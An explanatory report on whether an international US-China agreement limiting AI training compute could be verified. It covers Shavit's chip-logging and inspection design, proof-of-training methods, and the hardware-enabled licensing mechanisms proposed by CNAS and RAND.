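# Could an international agreement on AI computing power be verified?

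## Why rival states would need to verify a compute agreement

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Several proposals would have states limit the compute that their developers use, or report it to one another. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted an agreement in which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training. Because the parties do not trust each other, they made verification, the methods by which one party checks that another keeps the rules, a key part of the agreement. The Prover must show that it has kept the rules, and the Verifier checks. In an agreement between two great powers, each state would have both roles.

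### Compute and how to count it

A large AI model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. To set the weights, the developer trains the network on a huge body of text cut into short pieces called tokens. The network predicts each next token, and after every batch the software adjusts the weights in the direction that would have improved the predictions. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights can run the model. Training takes far too much arithmetic for one processor, so developers spread it over thousands of AI chips, specialised data-centre processors that exchange intermediate results over fast cables throughout the run. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model, released in 2024, on up to 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

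The unit of computing work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. As a common rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP per weight per token. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or roughly 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A chip's speed is given in FLOP/s, the number of these operations it performs per second. An H100 chip can reach about 10^15 FLOP/s on the arithmetic that training typically uses, and sustains perhaps 40 per cent of that in a real run. Analysts often express a mixed stock of chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same total computing speed.

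A compute threshold is an amount of compute above which a rule applies. The best-known example in law is the European Union's AI Act of 2024. Under the Act, authorities presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Its developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model for dangers and report serious incidents. At the 40 per cent rate, a single H100 would need about 800 years to perform 10^25 FLOP, and ten thousand of them would need about 29 days. The Act relies on developers to report their own totals, and the Commission can demand documents from firms that sell in Europe, but no government has the power to demand them from a rival government.

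Rules could also target a model's other ingredients, data and algorithms, but those are much harder to check. Anyone can copy a dataset onto a case of hard drives, and an algorithm may be a few pages of code or an idea in an engineer's head. Chips are physical objects that an inspector can count and identify by serial number, and ten thousand H100s with their servers and cooling draw more than ten megawatts of power. They also come from very few firms. Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and TSMC depends on one Dutch supplier, ASML, for its most advanced lithography machines.

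Governments already count chips when they license exports. Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026) reports that Washington cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 Nvidia H200 chips each. Very few had arrived by July, and in September Chinese customs was still blocking them. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attributed the shortage of orders to China's effort to build its own chip industry, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If that effort succeeds, a count based on Western firms' sales records will miss a growing share of China's compute. Compute thresholds also become outdated, because better algorithms let developers reach the same performance with fewer FLOP.

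### The assurance problem

Suppose two states, A and B, each choose between restraint and racing ahead with AI. Both would rather restrain together than race together, and each does worst if it holds back while the other races. The numbers below are invented to match these preferences, with A's payoff listed first.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | −5, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, −5 | 1, 1 |

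If A were certain that B would show restraint, A would too, since restraint would then give it 3 and racing only 2. But A has only B's promise. If A thinks B will keep that promise with probability p, restraint gives A an average of 3p − 5(1 − p), and racing gives 2p + (1 − p). Restraint is better only if p is above 6/7, about 86 per cent. Few governments would trust a rival's word that much, and B makes the same calculation about A, so both may end up racing even though both would prefer mutual restraint.

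Suppose inspections expose a secret race in time nine times out of ten, after which both sides race. A's average payoff when it restrains and B cheats rises from −5 to 0.4, while its average payoff from cheating falls from 2 to 1.1. With these figures, A should restrain if it thinks B is at least 24 per cent likely to do so. The inspections reduce the harm to A of being wrong about B, without making B any more honest.

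The example assumes that neither state would gain by racing alone, but many people expect that a lone racer would gain a great deal. If racing alone is worth 4 instead of 2, A does better by racing whatever it expects B to do, so an unverified promise fails. Inspection can still make restraint the better choice. If the other side catches a cheat in time with probability d, the cheat gets 4 − 3d on average, which is less than the 3 from mutual restraint once d passes one third. The potential victim would insist on a much higher probability, because it has far more to lose from a missed violation.

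Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a pact could work without trust if it had shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Opponents of a slowdown conclude from the same distrust that the United States has to race. As AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* summarizes their case, the United States could slow down but could not make sure that China was doing the same, and states would refuse any monitoring that might leak trade secrets.

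The probability d in the example combines three conditions, each of which can fail separately. First, the Verifier has to detect the violation, which is easier for declared compute, the uses that a party has reported, than for undeclared compute in a building nobody has mentioned. Second, the Verifier has to detect it in time. Ten thousand H100s reach 10^25 FLOP in a month, so an annual inspection could find the violation eleven months after the run ended, when copies of the weights might be anywhere. Third, somebody has to act on the finding, because a violator who expects only a protest has little reason to fear inspectors, however good they are. The American strategist Fred Iklé raised this third problem in a 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article, "After Detection—What?".

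### Nuclear and missile precedents

Supporters of AI verification usually point to nuclear arms control. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* credits verification technology with making extraordinary nuclear cooperation possible. It was written after staff at the major AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support tools for pacing AI.

The first is the safeguards system of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material, and the agency's inspectors measure, seal, film and sample it. For separated plutonium, the agency aims to detect the diversion of 8 kilograms within about a month. Both detection and enforcement have failed. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme alongside its declared sites, and inspectors uncovered the programme only after the Gulf War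 of 1991. That led to the Additional Protocol of 1997, which widened inspectors' access to undeclared activity. By 1992 the agency's analysts had found inconsistencies in North Korea's plutonium declaration, but the international response did not stop the programme, and the country tested a bomb in 2006.

The other model is START, the series of treaties by which Washington and Moscow limited their long-range missiles from 1991. New START, signed in 2010, allowed each side up to 18 on-site inspections a year and required a unique identifier on every missile. Inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while covers hid their design, which is a useful precedent for checking AI chips without seeing the models on them. The arrangement depended on both sides' continued consent. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, Russia suspended its participation in 2023,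 and the treaty expired in February 2026.

The comparison with nuclear arms control is weakest in what inspectors can learn by examining an object. START limited long-range missiles themselves, and a sample can reveal highly enriched uranium. But a chip used last month for a forbidden training run looks the same as one used to answer customers' questions. Counting chips therefore gives an upper limit on what a country could have trained, and little evidence of what it did train. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed an inspection system to try to fill that gap.

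A compute agreement would also differ from nuclear agreements in scale, ownership and membership. New START capped each side at 700 deployed missiles and bombers, all held by the military. AI chips number in the millions, and most belong to companies that use them for lawful business and guard their model weights and code from competitors. The IAEA regime mainly binds states without nuclear weapons, whereas a compute agreement would have to bind the two leading powers, the United States and China. Those two countries have never had an arms treaty with mutual inspections between them.

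### The United States and China in late 2026

The US and Chinese governments talk about AI risk, but their published commitments do not mention compute. Stan recounts that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed shared safety standards in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing. They went a little further in September, around Xi's state visit to Washington. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The American text uses Trump's preferred term for AI and sets up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. It also sets up a communication channel for incidents. The Chinese text has the same content but uses "AI" instead of "SI". In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) noted that nobody had explained which incidents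 would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reported that the channel was still under development on 12 November and that the governments also planned to exchange practices for testing advanced models.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Trump spoke afterwards of "joint guardrails" but gave no details. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) calls them "minimum guardrails" and is no more specific. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls for coordination against safety risks and for AI to remain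 under human control. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. Xinhua's account does not mention this, and Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side had said how it would work.

None of these statements limits compute or gives either side a right to check anything in the other's territory. Through an incident channel, each side learns only what the other chooses to report. Such a channel may still be a beginning. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, but they did not sign their first missile treaty with on-site inspections, the INF Treaty, until 1987. Trump and Xi are expected to meet next in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

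Scholars from both countries have gone further than their governments. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by twelve Chinese and Western authors, was published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November. It discusses how to turn broad goals into concrete, checkable claims. No inspector could test whether AI "remains under human control", in the words of the November statements, but one could test a claim that no run at a listed data centre exceeded a given number of FLOP. Shih and colleagues discuss three approaches to verification, which they regard as complementary. Roughly, oversight-based verification relies on people with access to sites and records, proof-based verification on mathematical or cryptographic evidence, and infrastructure-based verification on equipment in the chips and data centres. They write that the mechanisms vary in maturity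 and that practical arrangements will need more research and testing, as well as work with public authorities and industry.

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, think the obstacle to a deal is its terms, which better verification methods would not settle. They argue that China will not accept an agreement on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle China's progress to give Beijing a reason to prefer a mutual deal. Their claim about second place is persuasive, since a freeze at present levels would preserve the American lead even if verification were perfect. There is a precedent in the naval treaty of 1922, in which Japan accepted a smaller battleship quota than Britain and the United States, came to resent it, and gave notice of withdrawal in 1934. Threatening China is riskier. Chinese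 experts quoted by Qi (2026) in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, an article in the state-run *Global Times*, already see American calls for a slowdown as a way to contain China, and a threat to throttle its progress would seem to confirm that view.

A simpler objection is that neither government wants a slowdown. In September, Forlini (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* that both leaders had rejected the idea. Trump had written that the only guardrail America needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman had called the American debate "fear-mongering". In November, Bessent was still saying that American laboratories had to keep their lead. If these statements reflect what the two governments would want even from a deal that both sides kept, verification research is solving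 a problem that nobody in power has. But they are weak evidence of that, because a leader who would welcome mutual restraint but expects the other side to cheat has good reason to say the same things in public. Trump's public position on guardrails had also softened within ten weeks.

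## Shavit's 2023 design for catching forbidden training runs

Counting chips does not reveal what they were used for. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed that every AI chip should log traces of its work, which inspectors could compare with the owner's account. Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022 with about 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP. It had a quarter of the weights of DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, but outperformed it after training on more than four times as much text with about the same compute. DeepMind's researchers also projected how much compute larger models with the same balance of size and data would need. Shavit used these projections and the compute of existing models to calculate how many chips inspectors would have to examine to find training runs of each size.

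### What chips, owners and inspectors would do

A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so each chip in a training run holds a portion of the weights, and every training step changes that portion. Under Shavit's design, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) briefly stops the chip at random times, on average once every ten days in his calculations. It saves a copy of the weights in memory, called a weight snapshot, to the owner's storage and computes the snapshot's hash. A hash is a short string of characters that works as a fingerprint, because nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same hash. The chip stores the hash where the owner cannot alter it, or sends it to a server that the Verifier trusts. The hash does not reveal the weights, but it prevents the owner from later swapping the snapshot for a harmless one. The timing has to be random because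 an owner who knew it in advance could load other weights just before the snapshot.

The chip must also reject firmware that lacks the manufacturer's signature. Nvidia has used a similar lock to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics cards. A signature may reassure a government checking private companies, but in an agreement between the United States and China, the manufacturer may be on the Prover's side. Shavit acknowledges that a chipmaker and a Prover could together write firmware with a hidden way to disable the logging. He recommends open designs for the chip's security components so that both sides could examine them. He does not solve the problem that AI chips also run climate models and other scientific programs, which firmware cannot reliably distinguish from training. Until it can, some chips would have to be exempt, and the guarantee would cover only those that the owner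 submits to monitoring.

A weight snapshot is a long list of numbers that doesn't show how the model was trained. The Prover must therefore keep a training transcript of every run, containing the settings, the data in order of use, and checkpoints, which are copies of all the weights at regular intervals. The settings and data determine the weights almost exactly, so an invented transcript should not lead to the snapshot as a true one does. The Prover must keep transcripts even for small runs, because a portion of a small model's weights looks much like a portion of a large model's.

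Inspectors pick chips at random from a list of all the chips the Prover owns. They can visit the data centre, or the Prover can send the servers to a neutral site, which a state might prefer to having foreign inspectors in the building. The inspectors check each chip's serial number, read its stored hashes and look for signs of tampering. Shavit assumes that a state with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's defences, so he relies on tamper-evident packaging to make sure the attack leaves traces.

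A trusted cluster checks the transcript by repeating a few segments of the run, each from one checkpoint to the next, and comparing the resulting weights with the recorded ones. Repeating the whole run would take as much computing power as the original. Small hardware errors make exact repetition difficult, so the cluster accepts weights within a set distance of the recorded ones. The Prover loads its confidential files into the cluster, which checks that they match the hashes reported earlier, and the Verifier learns only whether the transcript passed. The cluster can then test whether the run followed the agreed rule, for instance by adding up its compute. Shavit suggests a separate cluster for each type of chip, so a US-Chinese agreement would probably need both Nvidia and Huawei machines.

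The design relies on tracking chips, so Shavit proposes a directory that records each chip's owner, starting at the factory, and is updated when a chip changes hands or breaks. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make good enough chips, and he thinks an international consortium could monitor those plants much as the IAEA monitors the production of nuclear fuel.

### How many chips to inspect

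Shavit's formula gives the number of chips, s, that inspectors must examine in each monitoring period:

s ≥ [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (H/(aTC))(1 − e^(−f·Tm)))] · (Tm/T)

- H is the size of the forbidden run in FLOP.
- a is the number of FLOP that one chip can perform in a day.
- T is the length of the run in days.
- C is the number of chips that the Prover owns.
- f is the average number of snapshots that a chip saves per day.
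- Tm is the length of the monitoring period in days, and also the longest acceptable delay between the end of a run and its detection.
- p is the probability of detection that the Verifier wants.

A run of H FLOP needs at least H/(aT) chips, so a randomly chosen chip took part in it with probability H/(aTC). The term 1 − e^(−f·Tm) is the probability that the chip saved at least one snapshot during the period. The product of these two probabilities is the chance that a single inspection finds evidence, and taking logarithms gives the number of inspections needed to find evidence at least once with probability p. If the run lasts several periods, the factor Tm/T spreads the inspections across them.

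One row of Shavit's table covers a hypothetical model with 280 billion weights, trained with 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP. An H100 working at 10^15 FLOP/s performs 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP a day, so the run would need about 3,820 H100s for 30 days. If the Prover owns 100,000 H100s, a random chip has a 3.8 per cent chance of having taken part. At an average of 0.1 snapshots a day, 95 per cent of chips save at least one in 30 days, which lowers the chance of finding evidence on a random chip to 3.6 per cent. To detect the run with 90 per cent probability, the formula gives 62.3, so inspectors would have to examine 63 chips a month, or about 760 a year. The table gives 771 a year, which is the result for a run that lasts a year instead of a month.

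The two results are close because a Prover gains little by training slowly on fewer chips. Each inspection is less likely to include one of those chips, but the run lasts through more rounds of inspection. Shavit calculates that stretching out a run lowers the probability of detection by less than 5 per cent, and he proves that spreading the run over more chips can only raise that probability.

A snapshot from the first H FLOP of a run does not prove a violation, since the Prover could have stopped there, so the formula's stated probability applies to runs that reach 2H. To catch runs of 10^25 FLOP with 90 per cent probability, the Verifier has to set H at half that figure and inspect about twice as many chips. Shavit also overestimates the inspections needed by assuming that chips work at full speed, which roughly offsets this increase. At a more realistic 40 per cent of full speed, the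 run would need two and a half times as many chips and would be easier to find.

A government could also spread a forbidden run over several companies, each contributing a few chips. Shavit therefore treats all the world's chips as a single pool. For ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, he estimates that finding a run of about 10^25 FLOP would take 232,000 chip inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors. The IAEA had 280 in 2021. Nobody has tested whether an inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, and the estimate leaves out the staff who would maintain the directory and run the trusted clusters.

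The results below apply Shavit's formula to a stock of 20 million H100-equivalents, a round figure assumed for late 2026. This calculation is not in Shavit's paper, but it keeps his other values. His C counts physical chips, but C and a enter the formula only as a product, so 8 million chips that are each 2.5 times as fast as an H100 give the same answer as 20 million H100s. In a mixed stock, inspectors would have to pick chips in proportion to their speed, or a Prover could hide a run on a few of the fastest.

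| Size of run (H) | Inspections a year | Inspectors, at 1,000 chips each |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 1.53 million | 1,530 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 153,000 | 153 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 15,300 | 15 |

The number of inspections needed grows tenfold each time the threshold falls by a factor of ten. A training run as small as that of Chinchilla, the model named in the title of Shavit's paper, would be very hard to catch. Finding one among ten million H100s would take 1.33 million inspections a year.

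### Proving that a training transcript is true

A snapshot from a forbidden run exposes the Prover only if the Verifier can recognise a false transcript. Shavit called the missing method for doing this "proof of training transcript". The method has to accept true transcripts with high probability and require few resources from the Verifier. It must also take enormous resources to forge a transcript that passes the check but differs substantially from the true one in its data or settings.

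Shavit's Verifier faces a harder problem than proof of learning, which Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021 to settle disputes over who trained a model. A thief may have the finished weights but not the history of the run, and forging that history is pointless if it takes more compute than training a model honestly. A state hiding a forbidden run, by contrast, knows the true history and can alter it selectively, and it may be willing to spend twice the compute of the original run on the deception. Researchers soon found ways to fool the early proof-of-learning protocols, and Shavit left a secure protocol for his harder problem to future work. He does see one advantage for the Verifier, which can keep some tests secret, as the IAEA does with some of its methods, because the Prover must commit to a transcript before learning which tests it will face.

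Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) offered a partial solution in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. Their main test uses short-term memorisation. A model predicts a passage unusually well just after training on it, and the effect then fades. In a true transcript, each checkpoint should therefore fit the data that came immediately before it better than other data. They found this pattern in a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights and in Pythia models with up to one billion. It was clearer in larger models but weaker near the end of training. Testing 1 per cent of the data takes the Verifier about 1.3 per cent of the run's compute. They also made the starting weights and the order of the data depend on a hash of the whole dataset. Changing a single character then changes both, which makes it impractical to search for a second dataset that would lead to the same model.

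Memorisation tests cannot find training data that the Prover left out of the transcript, because the Verifier does not know what to look for, but re-running a segment can detect it. In one experiment, the repeated weights differed measurably from the recorded ones when the Prover had added only 5 per cent of undeclared material. Modest additions in a few segments could still go undetected, and Choi and colleagues stress that their methods are not provably robust. This matters more for rules about data than for compute limits, because a large violation of a compute limit requires a lot of undeclared training. If a tenth of the segments contained undeclared training, re-running 44 random segments would have a 99 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

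Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, achieved higher detection rates. Their software records a compact fingerprint of the weights at every update and repeats a random 1 per cent of the updates. On models with up to two billion weights, it lengthened training by at most 19 per cent and reliably caught undeclared additions of data that the memorisation test missed. However, the method is meant for checking scientific claims, and its fast version assumes that the trainer cannot copy or alter a scrambled program on the trainer's own computer, which is a lot to assume of a state with skilled engineers. The largest model tested also had only about one two-hundredth as many weights as Llama 3.1 405B.

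Two other schemes from 2026 also have the trainer commit to a record before anyone chooses which parts to repeat. *OVIG* is for customers who hire someone else to train a model, and the trainer is paid only if every sampled part passes. *SciCheck* chooses segments using random numbers generated only after the trainer commits. It re-runs those segments because statistical tests alone cannot show that anyone actually did the computation.

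Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a computation followed certain steps without revealing its inputs, might one day replace the trusted cluster. Shavit considered them too slow for large training runs, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a RAND working paper, estimated that they would make training about 500,000 times as costly. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argue in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026) that proving small random samples of the work would reduce the burden on the trainer to between 2 and 10 per cent. They expect a deployable proof of concept in about 36 months. These are estimates, as nobody has built the system. It would need a proof of backpropagation, the calculation that determines how to adjust the weights, in the arithmetic that AI chips use. According to the paper, nobody has produced such a proof for a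 full language model, and failure to do so would force a redesign.

Some zero-knowledge proofs can already verify the outcome of training quickly. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) does so in less than a minute. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes proofs of this kind as showing that a model reaches a claimed score on inputs chosen by an auditor. The computation these proofs require does not depend on the number of training steps, so they cannot show how much compute the developer used. For enforcing a compute limit on the largest models, re-running segments of training in a trusted cluster is still more practical.

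### Shavit's assumptions in 2026

Shavit's system is useful only if the most capable models continue to need very large training runs, as those at the frontier still do. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, more than ten times as much as Llama 3.1 405B. But reaching a given level of ability now takes much less compute. Kimi K2, a Chinese model from the same year, uses only 32 billion of its roughly one trillion weights for each token and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, its training took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a tenth of what Llama 3.1 405B took, yet Kimi K2 outperforms that model on most benchmarks. A fixed threshold therefore misses a growing number of capable models, and lowering it quickly increases the number of inspections needed. Finding a run the size of Kimi K2's among 20 million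 H100-equivalents would take about half a million inspections a year.

Secret research could speed up this decline. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes how a state might develop better algorithms on hidden chips and then use those algorithms for larger runs in monitored data centres. Reviewing the monitored runs might expose the new methods, but not if the state also trained its models in secret.

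The assumption that large runs need specialised chips has held up better. The main advantage of these chips is how fast they exchange data. Shavit gives 900 gigabytes a second for an H100 and 64 for a leading consumer graphics card of the time. The developers of Llama 3.1 and Kimi K2 both used data-centre chips. Shavit warned that training on consumer cards might become practical, though substantially slower. Inspectors might then have to look for data centres, or for the fast network switches that connect large numbers of cards.

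The weakest part of the design looks like Shavit's hope that old chips without security features would gradually lose importance. He counted hundreds of thousands of such chips in 2023, and manufacturers have since sold millions more without firmware that logs weight snapshots. Existing security features can't replace that firmware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that the secure modes of current AI chips are suited to small tasks on a single chip, not to certifying a full frontier run. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report on a verification workshop, also finds them generally unsuitable for large-scale training and of limited use against sophisticated physical attacks.

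Older chips will make up a smaller share of the world's compute as new ones arrive, but whether they can be used for a training run above a fixed threshold depends on how many there are. Ten thousand H100s, enough for a month-long run of 10^25 FLOP, would be only 0.05 per cent of a stock of 20 million, so a rule at that level would require control over almost every old chip. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that giving inspectors more physical access can often substitute for missing technology. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a 2026 working paper, describes a system that keeps Shavit's random sampling of committed records but collects the evidence from network cables, so it does not have to rely on the chips' firmware.

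### Reinforcement learning and distant sites

Shavit wrote before developers began to use large amounts of compute for reinforcement learning. In this training, a model generates many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Generating a token takes about two FLOP per weight, compared with six for training on it. But the model has to produce tokens one after another, which leaves much of a chip's capacity idle. Generation can therefore occupy most of the chips in a run while contributing a much smaller share of the run's FLOP.

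An agreement would have to say whether computing used to generate training data counts towards the threshold. If it does, the Verifier needs to know whether chips that supposedly serve customers are really producing training data. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an online essay, suggests recomputing the outputs of such chips to check for hidden ones. Weight snapshots would also help. Reinforcement learning normally generates new attempts with frequently updated versions of the model, so a snapshot could reveal a version that matches no released model. It would not reveal an owner who trained another model on saved answers from a released one. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, a 2026 conference paper, tries to distinguish the two uses by testing for a property that its authors believe ordinary use has and frontier training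 necessarily lacks.

Reinforcement learning also makes the transcript harder to check. The model produces its training data during training, so the Prover cannot commit to the data in advance, and the protocol of Choi and colleagues does not apply. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest committing instead to the random numbers that the model uses to generate its outputs. Anyone with the weights could then reproduce those outputs exactly. They recommend starting with mathematics and programming, where a simple program can score the answers, but list the extension to reinforcement learning as an open problem.

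Training across distant sites poses less of a threat to Shavit's design, because his inspectors sample chips rather than buildings. Two sites with 5,000 H100s each are as easy to catch as one with 10,000, provided all the chips are in the directory. However, splitting a run lets a state use smaller buildings, which are easier to keep out of the directory. In 2024 Prime Intellect trained a ten-billion-weight model, INTELLECT-1, on data-centre chips across three continents. The run used one trillion tokens and took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, far below the thresholds under discussion. Larger distributed runs would be a greater problem for systems that record network traffic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that different parties may control the links between sites, and that their own protocol does not yet combine records from several locations.

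## Controls built into the chip: the CNAS and RAND proposals of 2024

Shavit's chips would record evidence for inspectors to examine later. Two American reports of January 2024 proposed chips that could also block unauthorised use. Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers wrote *Secure, Governable Chips* for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The research organisation RAND published *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a working paper by Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function built into a chip, or attached to it, that reports or limits how the chip is used.

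### The CNAS security module

The CNAS design adds a security module, a small protected processor, to every high-performance data-centre chip. The module checks that the chip's firmware is genuine and up to date, then looks for a current operating licence. This licence is a digital file valid only for that chip. The manufacturer or a regulator signs it with a secret key and has to renew it periodically. If the firmware or a required licence is out of date, the module blocks the chip. The issuer can therefore disable a chip by refusing to renew its licence if the chip was smuggled or its owner rejects a required check. Owners also have to install security fixes, because the chip will not run on the old firmware.

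The same module would support remote attestation, in which a chip produces a cryptographically signed report about itself and the software it runs. The manufacturer gives each chip its own secret key. When a program loads, the chip computes the program's hash, and it later uses the key to sign a report containing that hash and the program's result, such as the number of FLOP in a training run. The Verifier checks the signature to confirm that a genuine chip produced the report, and compares the hash with that of a program both sides have approved. The data and weights stay inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the chip that even its owner cannot read or alter, so the Verifier learns only what is in the report.

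The protection the module needs depends on who owns the chip, and CNAS considers three settings. In a minimally adversarial setting, owners have little reason to attack their own chips. In a covertly adversarial setting, owners would break the controls if they could do so unnoticed, so the hardware should be tamper-evident and inspectors should check it occasionally. In an openly adversarial setting, owners would break the controls even if others noticed, and only tamper-proof hardware would stop them. The online essay *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* matches these settings to three stages of development, starting with firmware updates that would take months but offer weak security.

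CNAS estimated that adequate physical protection would take leading chip firms 18 months to 4 years. It also acknowledged that someone would still have to track who owns the chips and, where required, inspect them for tampering. An agreement that relied on the security module would therefore also need something like Shavit's directory of chip owners.

### RAND's offline licences and fixed sets

Kulp and colleagues describe two mechanisms. Under one of them, offline licensing, each licence allows a chip a set amount of processing. The chip counts its own operations and deducts them from the allowance, so it does not need a permanent connection to the issuer. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Samar Ansari's 2026 review of 20 mechanisms, a chip whose licence had expired would fall back to 1 per cent of its normal performance. Similarly, Intel has sold processors with features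 that customers pay to unlock.

If a licence covers 10^21 FLOP, an H100 working at 40 per cent of its top speed would use it up in about 29 days. Ten thousand such licences would allow 10^25 FLOP. The issuer can add up the licences to find the most that an owner can have computed, but it does not know whether the ten thousand chips trained one large model or served customers.

The fixed set addresses that gap by allowing each chip to exchange data at full speed only with an authorised group and slowing its connections to chips outside the group. A group of 256 H100s would need about three years to perform 10^25 FLOP. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest encrypting the connections to enforce such a limit. Their report draws on an August 2024 workshop with specialists in hardware security, machine learning and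 policy. The problems it leaves open include attacks by states, leaks of trade secrets and the variety of network layouts that developers use.

With newer training methods, a fixed set might only slow the large training runs it is meant to prevent. One proposal would limit traffic outside the group to 1 gigabyte a second. At that speed, sending every weight of a model as large as Llama 3.1 405B, at two bytes per weight, takes about 14 minutes. INTELLECT-1 was trained across three continents, and its sites exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes. That model was small, however, and it is unclear whether the method can produce a frontier model.

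Rohlf (2024), in a critique of both reports, compares the mechanisms to the copy protection on films and software. He worries most about a flaw that all chips share, such as a programming error, because an attacker could use it to bypass the controls on every chip at almost no extra cost. Extracting a different secret key from each chip would be expensive. Ansari similarly argues that a state laboratory could open and modify a few chips, but that modifying thousands would be implausibly costly, so a back door inserted during design or manufacture is the more serious danger. Rohlf also points out that the controls achieve nothing if an adversary can get equally powerful chips without them.

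### From export controls to a treaty

Both reports were mainly about American export controls. The subtitle of RAND's paper refers to "technical solutions to exempt items" that would otherwise fall under those controls, and CNAS recommended offering chipmakers better access to foreign markets in return for security features. CNAS mentions international agreements as a later use. For export controls, an American firm can hold all the keys, because the United States only has to trust its own side. In a treaty with China, the same arrangement would give the United States control over the evidence and over China's chips.

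A chipmaker could use the firmware to help its own side cheat, as Shavit acknowledged. If it kept copies of the chips' secret keys, it could also forge their attestation reports. Beijing and Washington would therefore have little reason to trust reports from each other's chips if Nvidia and Huawei controlled the keys. Whoever signs the licences could also shut down the other side's data centres, including those that run banks and hospitals.

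Chinese regulators have already objected to much less. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. In August its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that back doors and kill switches would be a gift to hackers, though he did not object to optional software that the customer controls. CNAS also rejects secret back doors and wants owners to know about the licence. This answers the complaint about secrecy, but an American official could still decide not to renew a Chinese company's licence.

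Supporters of these mechanisms have two replies, both found in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024). The first is to add a separate processor in a protective enclosure, which would monitor everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. The second, which Shavit also recommends, is to use open security designs, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra. Publishing a design does not prove that a factory followed it, so each side would also have to pick finished chips at random, cut them open and compare the circuits with the published plans.

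They also suggest that all, or a majority, of a group of governments should have to approve each licence. This cannot work well if the group is only the United States and China. If both must approve, either can shut down the other's chips by refusing, and if one approval is enough, each can license its own violations. In a group of five where any three can approve, neither rival has a veto. But three governments could still permit a forbidden run or cut a member off, so the United States and China would each have to trust the other three members more than they trust each other.

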